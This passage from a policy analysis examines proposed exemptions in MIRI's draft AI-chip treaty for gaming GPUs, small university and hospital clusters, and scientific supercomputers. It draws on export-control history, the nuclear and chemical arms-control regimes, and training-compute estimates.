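- In the second, it invests massively and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
- In the third, better enforcement reduces legal access and forces the stockpiler to rely partly on smuggling.

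IAPS concluded that a well-resourced effort could produce a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs within ten years. Improved policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast in 2035. The consumer GPUs would be too few to keep up with frontier AI development, and would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips. They would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model on the scale that the researchers expected of GPT-5.

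A threefold disadvantage is roughly the difference in rated speed between an RTX 4090 and an H100. This suggests that slow links and small memory would slow the cards down much less than one might expect, after the substantial engineering effort that IAPS says they would need. A buyer can make up for the difference in rated speed by buying three times as many cards.

The premise is even weaker under MIRI's draft than under export controls. Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind the frontier, so hardware that falls short of the frontier is a smaller worry. MIRI wants to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP. About 350 RTX 4090s running at half their rated speed would reach that total in 100 days. If poor connections between the cards cut their speed to a tenth of the rated figure, the run would take 1,750 cards, which a medium-sized company could buy and house.

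Firms have recently tried this with similar hardware. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, which relays a report in The Information, ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that large numbers of linked RTX Pro 5500 cards could pretrain small AI models. Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card for professional desktop computers, with the same number of processing cores as the RTX 5090 and much more memory. Its performance was still a real limitation, and the companies were asking server manufacturers to improve it. The article is second-hand and doesn't give the models' sizes, but a small model by 2026 standards could well exceed MIRI's limits.

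### Spread over millions of homes

Enforcing a rule in people's homes would be very intrusive and would turn up almost nothing. This is the best reason to spare gamers, but it supports a quantity limit just as well, since hardly any household has 38 of the fastest gaming cards. Exempting the cards themselves would add protection only for people who have collected many of them in one place, and this reason doesn't apply to them.

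Large buyers have been adapting gaming cards for AI for years. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, a summary of an early 2024 Financial Times report, describes factories and workshops that stripped thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month and put their core components on new circuit boards. Industry experts regarded this as a rough workaround. The cards were worse at the high-precision calculations needed to train some large models, and slow connections between them limited the gains from adding more.

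Purchases then grew sharply. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs that year. Tom's Hardware says that most were RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000 workstation cards and RTX 5090 gaming cards. Chinese demand exceeded 5 million AI chips by a wide margin, while domestic suppliers expected to provide about 3.5 million. Companies also liked Nvidia's cards because their engineers already knew CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

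The purchases were mainly for running models. 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, reports that the cards were good enough for simpler work such as "prefill", the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt before writing an answer. They were slower at most tasks than Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip. The report shows that gaming and workstation cards can move into AI data centres in bulk, but it gives much less evidence about their use in training.

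Neither account gives the number of gaming cards among the million. If only one in ten was an RTX 5090, those cards alone would equal about 42,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre a quarter of that size, but the cards could just as well be in many smaller ones. For comparison, the IAPS simulations spread hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer cards over a decade, and don't include workstation cards.

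Demand from AI companies has also raised doubts about how long gamers will be able to get the fastest cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a claim by leakers that Nvidia would reserve the chip inside the RTX 5090 for professional and data-centre products. Nvidia has denied it. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* reports that Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's personal computing business, said at an event in Taipei that production was continuing despite tight supply. He gave no production figures. *NVIDIA Assures Consumers That The RTX 5090 Has Not Been Discontinued* adds that Malaysian shops still stocked the card at an average of RM28,000, more than three times its launch price. A growing share of buyers at that price may not be gamers.

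### Bought for other uses

A buyer's purpose is a poor guide to how a card's next owner will use it, or to the chip inside. The RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, both have 21,760 cores, but the Pro 5500 has 84 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. Tom's Hardware describes a third version with 24,064 cores and 96 GB that can sell for $15,000. The manufacturer decides which chips become gaming products, so exempting gaming products would let Nvidia decide part of the treaty's scope.

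Since October 2023, US export controls have treated chips "designed or marketed for use in data centers" more strictly than others. Gaming cards need a licence for export to China only if their total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, which includes the RTX 4090. According to IAPS, these cards can still qualify for a special exception from licensing, at the discretion of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the controls.

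IAPS recommended that BIS eventually replace the distinction with a technical one, but keep it for the time being because precise technical definitions are hard to write in a way that chip designers can't get around, and IAPS knew of none that was good enough. It also wanted BIS to deny the exception to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads, and to require exporters to check their customers. Manufacturers could help by making gaming cards more distinct from data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's driver licence already forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres, and Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some of them.

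Nvidia had a commercial reason to do that, since it wants businesses to buy its more expensive products. IAPS warns that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to sell to China's AI companies. A treaty that exempted gaming cards by type would reverse the incentive worldwide, because an exempt card would be worth more to anyone who wanted to train in secret and to many honest businesses that wanted to avoid inspectors.

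Workstation cards show how quickly companies design products to fall just outside a legal restriction. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to avoid triggering the US restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several Chinese companies planned to buy tens of thousands before China's internet regulator told them to cancel their orders. A year later, the card was among the main purchases in the Financial Times report.

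Orders for the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia unveiled in September 2026, were much larger. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* put the three companies' orders at more than 3 million cards, mainly for inference, and later reports gave higher totals for China as a whole. Few of the cards had arrived, and Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would deliver tens of thousands over the following months. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia had also been developing a server rack for 256 of these cards, which are nominally for desktops, but put the project on hold while it waited for guidance from both governments. One rack would have almost 17 times the memory that MIRI's draft allows an exempt owner.

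Stockton writes that the RTX 5090 is subject to US export limits and the RTX Pro 5500 isn't. If so, US rules are tougher on the gaming card than on the version with more than twice the memory. This is probably because TPP measures speed and ignores memory, so a manufacturer can slow a chip down to pass the test and still sell something very useful for AI. The RTX 5090's status is unclear, because Tom's Hardware counts it among the export-compliant cards that Chinese firms bought. The RTX 5090 has Chinese variants, so the two articles may refer to different products.

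MIRI's memory limit would apply to the RTX Pro 5500 regardless of its rated speed or what Nvidia calls it. Sixteen cards have 1,344 GB of memory in total, which is over the limit, so an owner could keep at most 15.

US regulators have also moved towards quantity thresholds. In November 2026 BIS announced a rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, which the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes as the latest step to limit Chinese AI training. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s), whether at one site or across linked sites. That is 47 times MIRI's line. The rule still relies on a list of controlled chips,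 so the threshold supplements device classification.

### "Consumer" as a legal category

Exempting "consumer" cards from consolidation doesn't work. Below 16 H100-equivalents, the exemption adds nothing because the quantity limit already spares gamers. Above that, it would exempt rendering farms and former crypto mines, along with any company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards. Gaming cafés and shops do need relief from relocation and from notice before each sale, but a rule can provide that without giving the cards a special status.

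One advantage of a device exemption is that it would be harder to take away than a threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the international body could lower the threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. If the threshold fell threefold a year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would reach a single RTX 5090 in a little over three years. Gamers might want a promise that their cards will never be covered.

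The treaty could also express that promise as a number, by fixing a household allowance of, say, 1 H100-equivalent that only the member governments could reduce. The same allowance could serve as the missing minimum in the clauses on new chips, transfers and disposal. It would cover a single gaming card for a fairly long time, since the RTX 5090 is only about 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090 by TPP, and at that rate a single card wouldn't exceed 1 H100-equivalent for another four generations. But if algorithms improved enough for one gaming PC to train a dangerous model, governments would have to choose between keeping the promise and enforcing the treaty.

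## Small research clusters

The 16-H100 threshold exempts gamers, but it helps universities, hospitals and research institutes much less because they buy data-centre GPUs by the server and keep them in one room for many people to share.

*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) gives a detailed inventory of such clusters, based on data collected in October 2024 from eight universities and CSIRO, the national science agency. Each institution had between 38 and 490 GPUs. Together they had about 2,200, used by more than 6,000 researchers. AI work took up most of the GPU time at most institutions, but researchers also simulated molecules, processed electron-microscope images and analysed astronomical data. The clusters fill the gap between desktop computers and the two national supercomputing centres. Students and early-career researchers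 use them to test methods and produce the first results they need to win time on the national machines.

At least eight of the nine institutions would exceed MIRI's threshold, sometimes with very old hardware. The University of Sydney had 108 V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Together they are only about as fast as 14 H100s. But each V100 has at least 16 GB of memory, so the cluster has at least 1,728 GB, which is over the November draft's limit of 1,280 GB. Seventeen 80 GB A100s, from the generation before the H100, would also exceed that limit, though they are only about as fast as 5 H100s.

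A typical project uses only a few of a cluster's GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 229 first authors, most of them academics, who had worked on large general-purpose models. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and around half used no more than four. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11.7 percent of the 2025 language-processing conference papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median capacity in 2025 was 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations per second, equal to four A100s or about 1.3 H100s.

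These figures are probably too low. Many papers don't mention hardware, and 65 of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check understated the number of GPUs used. But even if true usage were several times the reported figure, a typical project would stay far below 16 H100s. The line would affect academics mainly because they share machines. For example, twenty students using four GPUs each need a cluster of 80.

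Those students can train only modest models. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024 and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster couldn't spread a job over several machines. The survey is small and old, but newer ones seem scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on a 2024 survey with the same typical figure of four GPUs.

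Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train Pythia, a family of openly released language models, from scratch. They timed a few training steps on each set of GPUs with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, then extrapolated from the fastest.

| Size of model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 8 days | 4 days |
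| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 31 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 69 days | 32 days |

Eight H100s running for 32 days at half their rated 16-bit speed perform about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest model would therefore slightly exceed the draft's Monitored Threshold, and the smaller two would not. Most of the academics surveyed adapted existing models, ran them, or trained small ones rather than training models from scratch.

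### A group with 32 H100s

Suppose a university medical imaging group owns four servers with eight H100s each. The 32 chips would have cost about $1 million in 2025. That is twice as many chips as MIRI's limit allows, but the group would be exempt under the threshold of about 64 H100s that one of MIRI's readers proposed.

The group couldn't escape the rule by selling two servers or lending them to another department, because that would break up a covered cluster. Within 120 days the government would have to register all 32 chips, and the group would almost certainly have to send the servers away. The university's main computing centre would probably not be allowed to take them, since the draft would require clusters under roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents to move and none of the nine Australian institutions has 500 GPUs.

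The international body would need 14 days' notice of the move and would have to approve it, although the draft presumes approval for chip transfers among members. The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated ordinary computers. University clusters usually mix the two, so the group could end up with its GPUs in one city and its other processors in another. Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that this separation isn't strictly necessary and may not be worth the inconvenience.

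From then on the group would log in over the network. It could start any run of up to about 3.7 days without approval, but even replacing a failed GPU would involve the international body. Much of its work would continue as before, since adapting an existing model to public images requires only a login.

Patient records are the hardest case, because a hospital may let the group use its scans only on machines inside the hospital's own network. Moving the chips would end that project unless the hospital, and perhaps a regulator or ethics committee, agreed to send the records to the declared facility. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the international body's staff must also have supervised access to all the training data, and the body may refuse a run if they don't get it. Scher and colleagues want access logs and protections against copying, partly to keep health information private. Smaller runs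 don't trigger this requirement, but inspectors may still want to re-run samples of the group's work, and they would need the patient records to do so.

A hospital could avoid consolidation by keeping its own cluster to 16 H100s or fewer. That is about 13 times the median capacity that Chen and colleagues found in research papers, so it should be enough for a lot of medical work. This option wouldn't help a large hospital that already has 40 H100s.

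Researchers who experiment on hardware need physical access to it, because they measure power use, replace firmware, change the cooling or rewire the connections between chips. Some of them might be developing the tamper-resistant monitoring that Scher and colleagues hope will let governments watch chips wherever they are, in which case taking away their chips would delay the technology that could replace consolidation. Scientists whose microscopes send images straight to nearby GPUs would be less affected, because a fast enough connection to remote GPUs might meet their needs.

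Most teaching would continue, because students already use clusters through a terminal or a web browser. A course on building and repairing clusters needs hardware students can handle, but a few old GPUs would be enough, and they would be exempt.

For students who use the chips without booking, the effect of consolidation would depend on the terms of access. If the facility reserves the group's 32 chips for the group, a student can still start a job at midnight. If the facility shares them with other users, the student joins a queue. Some of the academics in the 2024 survey already waited two or three days for GPUs at their own universities, and longer before deadlines. Formal applications would be slower, and a student with a few months to write a thesis can't spend many weeks waiting for reviewers. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts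 87 academic clusters, of which ten were open only to particular research groups, twelve required a peer-reviewed proposal and only nine accepted a simple request.

### Is remote use enough?

MIRI replies that owners of small clusters would work as cloud customers already do. For universities this is largely right. Five of the nine Australian institutions already kept their clusters in commercial or managed data centres. Their researchers worked remotely, so relocation might change little more than who hosts the hardware.

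Cost is a fairly weak objection to moving the cluster in the example. The group would keep its own chips and would need only space, electricity and a network connection, which its university already provides in some form. A government that forced the move could reasonably pay any extra cost. The group would be in real trouble only if inspectors switched its chips off, because it couldn't afford to rent others. In the 2024 survey, 85 percent of the academics had no budget for cloud computing, which Khandelwal and colleagues explain by its price. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

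Some users need GPUs on site because their records can't leave the building, their researchers have to open the hardware, or their instruments need GPUs beside them. These users tend to buy their own machines, so the experience of cloud customers is weak evidence about them. Cloud customers can also change provider or take their work back in-house if the service is bad. Owners whose machines have been relocated can't, so they have little leverage over queues, prices or outages.

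### How other regimes exempt small quantities

Governments have exempted small quantities of dangerous or sensitive goods before, and have used quite different methods to stop people from combining exempt amounts into larger ones.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Its low-volume exception allowed a buyer to receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than 100 times MIRI's threshold. The exception excluded China and other countries under US arms embargoes. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders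 fell below the limit, especially orders from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

The limit covered everything an owner received in a calendar year, whoever shipped it. Buyers had to certify that an order wouldn't put them over the limit. Exporters had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days and report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. They could not use the exception to sell through distributors, which made it harder to hide the final owner. But a buyer could get another 1,700 H100s every January, and because the limit applied to each owner, somebody with several companies could try to use it several times.

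The exception was never properly tested, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, shortly before most of it was due to apply. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Like MIRI's threshold, the exception's limit would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts 1,700 H100s into about 742 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. On that conversion, a server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a laboratory that replaced its one old server with the newer model would cross MIRI's threshold.

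Nuclear safeguards have a much stricter exemption. INFCIRC/153 is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model for the inspection agreements that states without nuclear weapons must sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 37, a state may ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so two kilograms at 50 percent enrichment use up the whole allowance. Paragraph 36 separately exempts some material based on how it is used, such as gram quantities inside measuring instruments.

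The one-kilogram limit applies to the whole country at any one time, so a hundred laboratories would have to share it. Even if a government collected all of it, it would have only one of the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb. Paragraph 38 requires safeguards to resume if exempt material is to be processed or stored with safeguarded material. States that have accepted the later Additional Protocol must also tell the agency how much material is exempt under paragraph 37, where it is and what it is for.

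The Chemical Weapons Convention is more relaxed. Its strictest list, Schedule 1, includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring itself or admitting inspectors. This allowance does not cover work on protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory that makes more needs its government's approval and must be declared.

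The allowance applies to each facility, and the convention does not limit the number of such laboratories, so a hundred of them could legally make almost ten kilograms a year. The convention does cap each country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne, and it bans making any amount for weapons. Since the small laboratories report nothing to the international inspectors, only their own government can add up what they make.

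MIRI's threshold works more like the chemical allowance. It limits each cluster and bans pooling, but doesn't cap a country's total exempt chips. The nuclear method wouldn't work here because it would require a national allowance too small for a prohibited training run. Thirty-two H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so an entire country would have to share fewer than four servers. A government could set a higher national cap, but to enforce it, it would have to know who has the exempt chips. That would mean registering small owners, which is much of what the exemption was meant to avoid.

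### Four ways to treat research clusters

| Remedy | What happens to the 32 H100s | Who could abuse it | How somebody might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher line for accredited institutions, for example 100 H100s | They stay, undeclared | Companies working through a friendly laboratory; governments that accredit front organisations | Purchase contracts, sales records, reports by staff |
| Declaration in place with light inspection | They stay, registered | The group itself, between visits | Missing serial numbers, gaps in job logs, unexplained power use |
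| Shared national facilities | The group uses a common machine | Users who disguise their jobs; officials who favour allies | Job records in one place, complaints from rejected applicants |
| No exemption | They move | Owners who stay silent; departments that each buy 16 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, gives evidence of how buyers abuse academic status. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted US chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 and used their academic status to justify the imports. The GPUs were often buried in large orders for many products. C4ADS says the purchases obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies, though some of the ties are indirect. Fifty-six chips are not many, and C4ADS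 found them by reading procurement contracts, so public institutions may be easier to watch than private ones.

A higher exemption threshold for accredited institutions is riskier when the government wants to cheat, since the government decides whom to accredit. Fifty institutions with 100 H100s each would have 5,000 undeclared chips. If the government brought these chips together, it could use them to perform more than 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days. An international body could approve the list of institutions, but it would then have to judge which universities are genuine, and governments would resent that.

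Declaration in place deals with this better because inspectors have a list of chips to count. The group would need at least 37 days to reach the threshold for either training ban, so monthly visits would give inspectors a chance to stop a prohibited run before it finished, as long as the logs and power records were accurate. Inspectors could easily miss a run that required approval but was not banned.

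MIRI's notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website reject monitoring outside declared sites for now, because today's chips lack the security features it would need. The notes cite an estimate that developing good security features would take two to five years, and suggest that retrofitting existing chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking them. This objection is strong for a state willing to forge records but much weaker for a university group in a country whose regulators want the agreement to work, where students and technicians would also see what was going on. If retrofitting took only a year or two, governments would be moving hundreds of university clusters within 120 days to solve a fairly temporary problem.

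Abuse is easiest to spot at shared facilities, because one operator has the records of every job. Shared facilities would also help researchers who have no cluster. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the institution's only GPUs were four gaming cards in a desktop. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US federal programme that gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

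Allen and Taufer report that the leading research universities accounted for about 71 percent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. Funding is also uncertain. The award behind ACCESS, the programme that allocates much of this time, ends in 2027. A centre that received $35 million in September 2026 is still working out how the permanent AI resource will operate. If a treaty took away a small university's servers and offered a national machine instead, the university's research would depend on whether the next budget funded that machine. Hospitals and hardware laboratories would still have the problems they have with any remote machine.

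A rule with no exemption is the simplest to write, and it avoids arguments about which institutions deserve special treatment. But clusters this small are hard to find, so the rule would rely on owners to declare them. A professor who expects to lose the servers has more reason to keep quiet than one who only has to register them. Universities that expected the agreement could also buy separate clusters of 16 for different buildings, keep the links between them slow, and declare nothing.

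Of the four options, declaration in place is best for the group with 32 H100s, combined with shared facilities for researchers who have no hardware. Relocation makes more sense where inspectors can't trust the national regulator, or where an owner refuses visits. That would treat the same servers differently in different countries, and governments whose clusters had to move would object.

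## Scientific supercomputers

MIRI's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", but the draft would let the owners of the largest ones keep them. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, monitoring need only show that a large site does non-AI work or permitted AI work, so a national centre that simulates storms or colliding galaxies could keep operating. An exemption would affect the remaining duties, which are registration, inspections, notice of chip transfers, and shutdown if inspectors can't tell what the machine is doing.

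The notice rule alone would be a nuisance because each chip replacement would need the international body's approval. If one percent of the chips in a 45,000-chip machine fail each year, technicians replace about nine a week. Allowing operators to keep a declared stock of spares on site would fix this without lifting any other duty.

### How large the machines are

TOP500 (2026) ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, measured in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second). H100-equivalents depend instead on the number of AI chips and their speed with shorter numbers. The number of chips can be worked out from TOP500's core count, which includes each block of processing units inside a GPU. El Capitan's AMD MI300A chips each have 24 ordinary cores and 228 GPU blocks, so its 11,340,000 cores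 come to 45,000 chips. An MI300A performs about 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost the same as an H100.

The last column of the table assumes that the whole machine trains one model with 16-bit numbers at half its rated speed. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the times on most of these machines, but Frontier's older chips would be no faster.

| Machine | Site | 64-bit benchmark, petaflops | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
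|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 1,809 | 45,000 AMD MI300A | about 44,600 | 13 hours |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 1,353 | 38,400 AMD MI250X | about 14,900 | 38 hours |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1,000 | 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | about 23,500 | 24 hours |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 435 | 10,750 Nvidia GH200 | about 10,750 | 52 hours |

The benchmark is a poor guide to AI capacity. Frontier is faster than JUPITER at 64-bit arithmetic but has about a third fewer H100-equivalents. The mismatch is larger with newer chips. Oak Ridge's Lux, which opened to scientists in November 2026, has a little over 4,000 AMD GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak speed as 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers and 20,000 with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit speed is equivalent to about 10,100 H100s. Lux's benchmark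 score is less than a sixth of Frontier's, but its AI capacity is two-thirds of Frontier's.

Under the draft, a site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay if inspectors can secure it. All four machines in the table exceed that threshold, though Alps only barely. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that South Korea's Hanggang, the largest newcomer on the November 2026 list, uses the same Nvidia chips as Alps. Hanggang's score of 342.6 petaflops implies about 8,500 of them, which puts it below the threshold, where the draft promises less.

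Smaller public machines would have to leave their current sites. A thousand chips like those in Alps would score about 40 petaflops. For machines of this type, the draft's cut-off for compulsory relocation therefore lies between the 50th machine on the November list, which scored 55.8 petaflops, and the 100th, which scored 22.7. The last machine on the list could have as few as 70 such chips. Fifty-eight percent of the listed machines use accelerators, and many of those would have to move under a rule meant to leave supercomputers where they are.

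The fastest machine in the world may have no AI chips. China's LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, runs entirely on ordinary processors. MIRI's definition counts only AI chips, but Scher and colleagues say in their notes that any chips owners could configure for AI need monitoring above the threshold. LineShine's results support monitoring such chips. According to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), it reached 7,920 petaflops on a second benchmark, which mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic, and took fourth place. JUPITER had held that place in November 2025, according to TOP500 (2025). The benchmark isn't a training run, but a machine that beats JUPITER's 23,500 Nvidia GPUs on it shouldn't escape inspection because its processors aren't called AI chips.

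The main machines of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US weather service use ordinary processors and are far smaller than LineShine. A rule covering "every supercomputer" would make both services declare hardware that poses very little risk.

### Simulation and training

A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture pass between them over a short time, often a few minutes. It repeats this calculation until the end of the forecast. Rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps, so programmers have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Training a neural network tolerates much less precise arithmetic. Each step moves the parameters in only roughly the right direction, so 16-bit numbers with about three significant digits are usually good enough.

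The two jobs also use the network differently. In a simulation, each chip holds one patch of the atmosphere and mostly exchanges data about the patch's edges with the chips holding neighbouring patches. In training, each chip works out corrections from its own share of the data, and all the chips have to combine their corrections before the next step, so traffic crosses the whole machine in large, regular bursts.

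Many simulations spend most of their time fetching scattered numbers from memory and little on arithmetic. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops on a benchmark that imitates this work, which is about one percent of its score on the linear-equations benchmark. AI training multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, which uses far more of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

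The same GPU can run simulations and train AI models because its maker sells it to both kinds of customer. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, a fifteenth of its speed with 16-bit numbers. Simulations and large training runs both need fast memory and fast links between chips. A centre that buys the best available machine for physics therefore also gets a good machine for language models.

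Scientists have also been moving towards lower-precision numbers. In 2021 ECMWF switched its main atmospheric forecasts from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers and used the computing time it saved to divide the atmosphere into more layers. So an inspector who saw little 64-bit arithmetic on a weather supercomputer could not infer that somebody was training an AI model.

### Alps and Apertus

Governments have decent reasons to exempt scientific supercomputers from consolidation. The machines produce storm warnings and climate projections that benefit the wider public, and a forecast is useless if it arrives late. Research centres publish their locations and hardware, and most are owned by public bodies with no commercial reason to race towards superintelligence. Scientists apply for time, committees award it to named projects, and software on the machine records who ran each job and for how long.

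The quantities are also small by commercial standards. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest known AI data centres use 15.8 million H100-equivalents. The four machines in the table have about 94,000, or 0.6 percent of that. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the world's stock. They make this point about newly produced chips, but it applies here too, since El Capitan could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than a day regardless of how many chips commercial data centres have.

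Being on the TOP500 list is also a limited safeguard. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and LineShine was unlisted until it appeared in first place in June 2026. The list includes machines owned by the oil company Eni and Microsoft's cloud business, so a listed supercomputer isn't necessarily used for public science. Intelligence services could probably find sites this large without the list, but they couldn't tell from outside what the chips were doing.

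The Alps supercomputer is the best test because every argument for exemption applies to it. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs it for researchers, and MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, produces its forecasts there. In September 2025, CSCS and two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on up to 4,096 of Alps's chips. Apertus has an 8-billion-parameter version and a 70-billion-parameter version, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words).

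A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger run was about six times the size at which MIRI's draft would ban runs outright, and larger than the run that produced DeepSeek-R1. The draft would have allowed the smaller run only with advance approval and inspectors watching. At half their rated speed, 4,096 of the chips would take about 36 days to complete the larger run, and the whole of Alps would take two weeks.

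Apertus involved no deception. Its developers published the model, its training data and their methods, and intended it as a public alternative to commercial models. An exemption for public scientific work would have fully covered it. The people who award time on Alps would have had no reason to object, since building an open language model is a respectable research project.

Apertus did no harm and was well behind the best commercial models of 2025, but that supports a higher training limit, not an exemption for scientific supercomputers. The same argument would apply to a private company that trained the same model on rented chips. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP can't sensibly let a state exceed it by using its own computer. The draft's carve-outs for larger runs are meant for specific uses such as medical technology, while the limit is meant for systems like general-purpose language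 models.

Lux, Oak Ridge's newest supercomputer, serves the Genesis Mission, a US programme that President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the order calls for AI agents that automate research and for scientific foundation models trained on federal data. Foundation models are large models that users can adapt to many tasks. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission gets about half of Lux's time, and AMD, which made the chips, gets the rest. Regulators applying a purpose exemption would have to classify Lux as a scientific machine, a commercial one or an AI training centre, although it is all three.

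### Weather models that are trained

Weather forecasting now often involves training neural networks. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on about four decades of reconstructed past weather. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while a conventional model takes far longer on a supercomputer. In February 2025, ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its own neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, alongside those from its physics model.

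These networks are small. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, roughly a two-thousandth of the number in the larger Apertus. Its developers trained it for about four weeks on 32 Google TPUs, each rated at 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

32 × 275 trillion × 2.42 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed

If GraphCast's 32 chips ran at half their peak speed, its training took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the draft's Monitored Threshold. ECMWF trained an early version of its network in about a week on 64 A100s, which comes to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the same method, below the threshold. GraphCast's chips are equivalent to only about 9 H100s, so an exempt cluster could have trained it, although the run would probably have needed approval.

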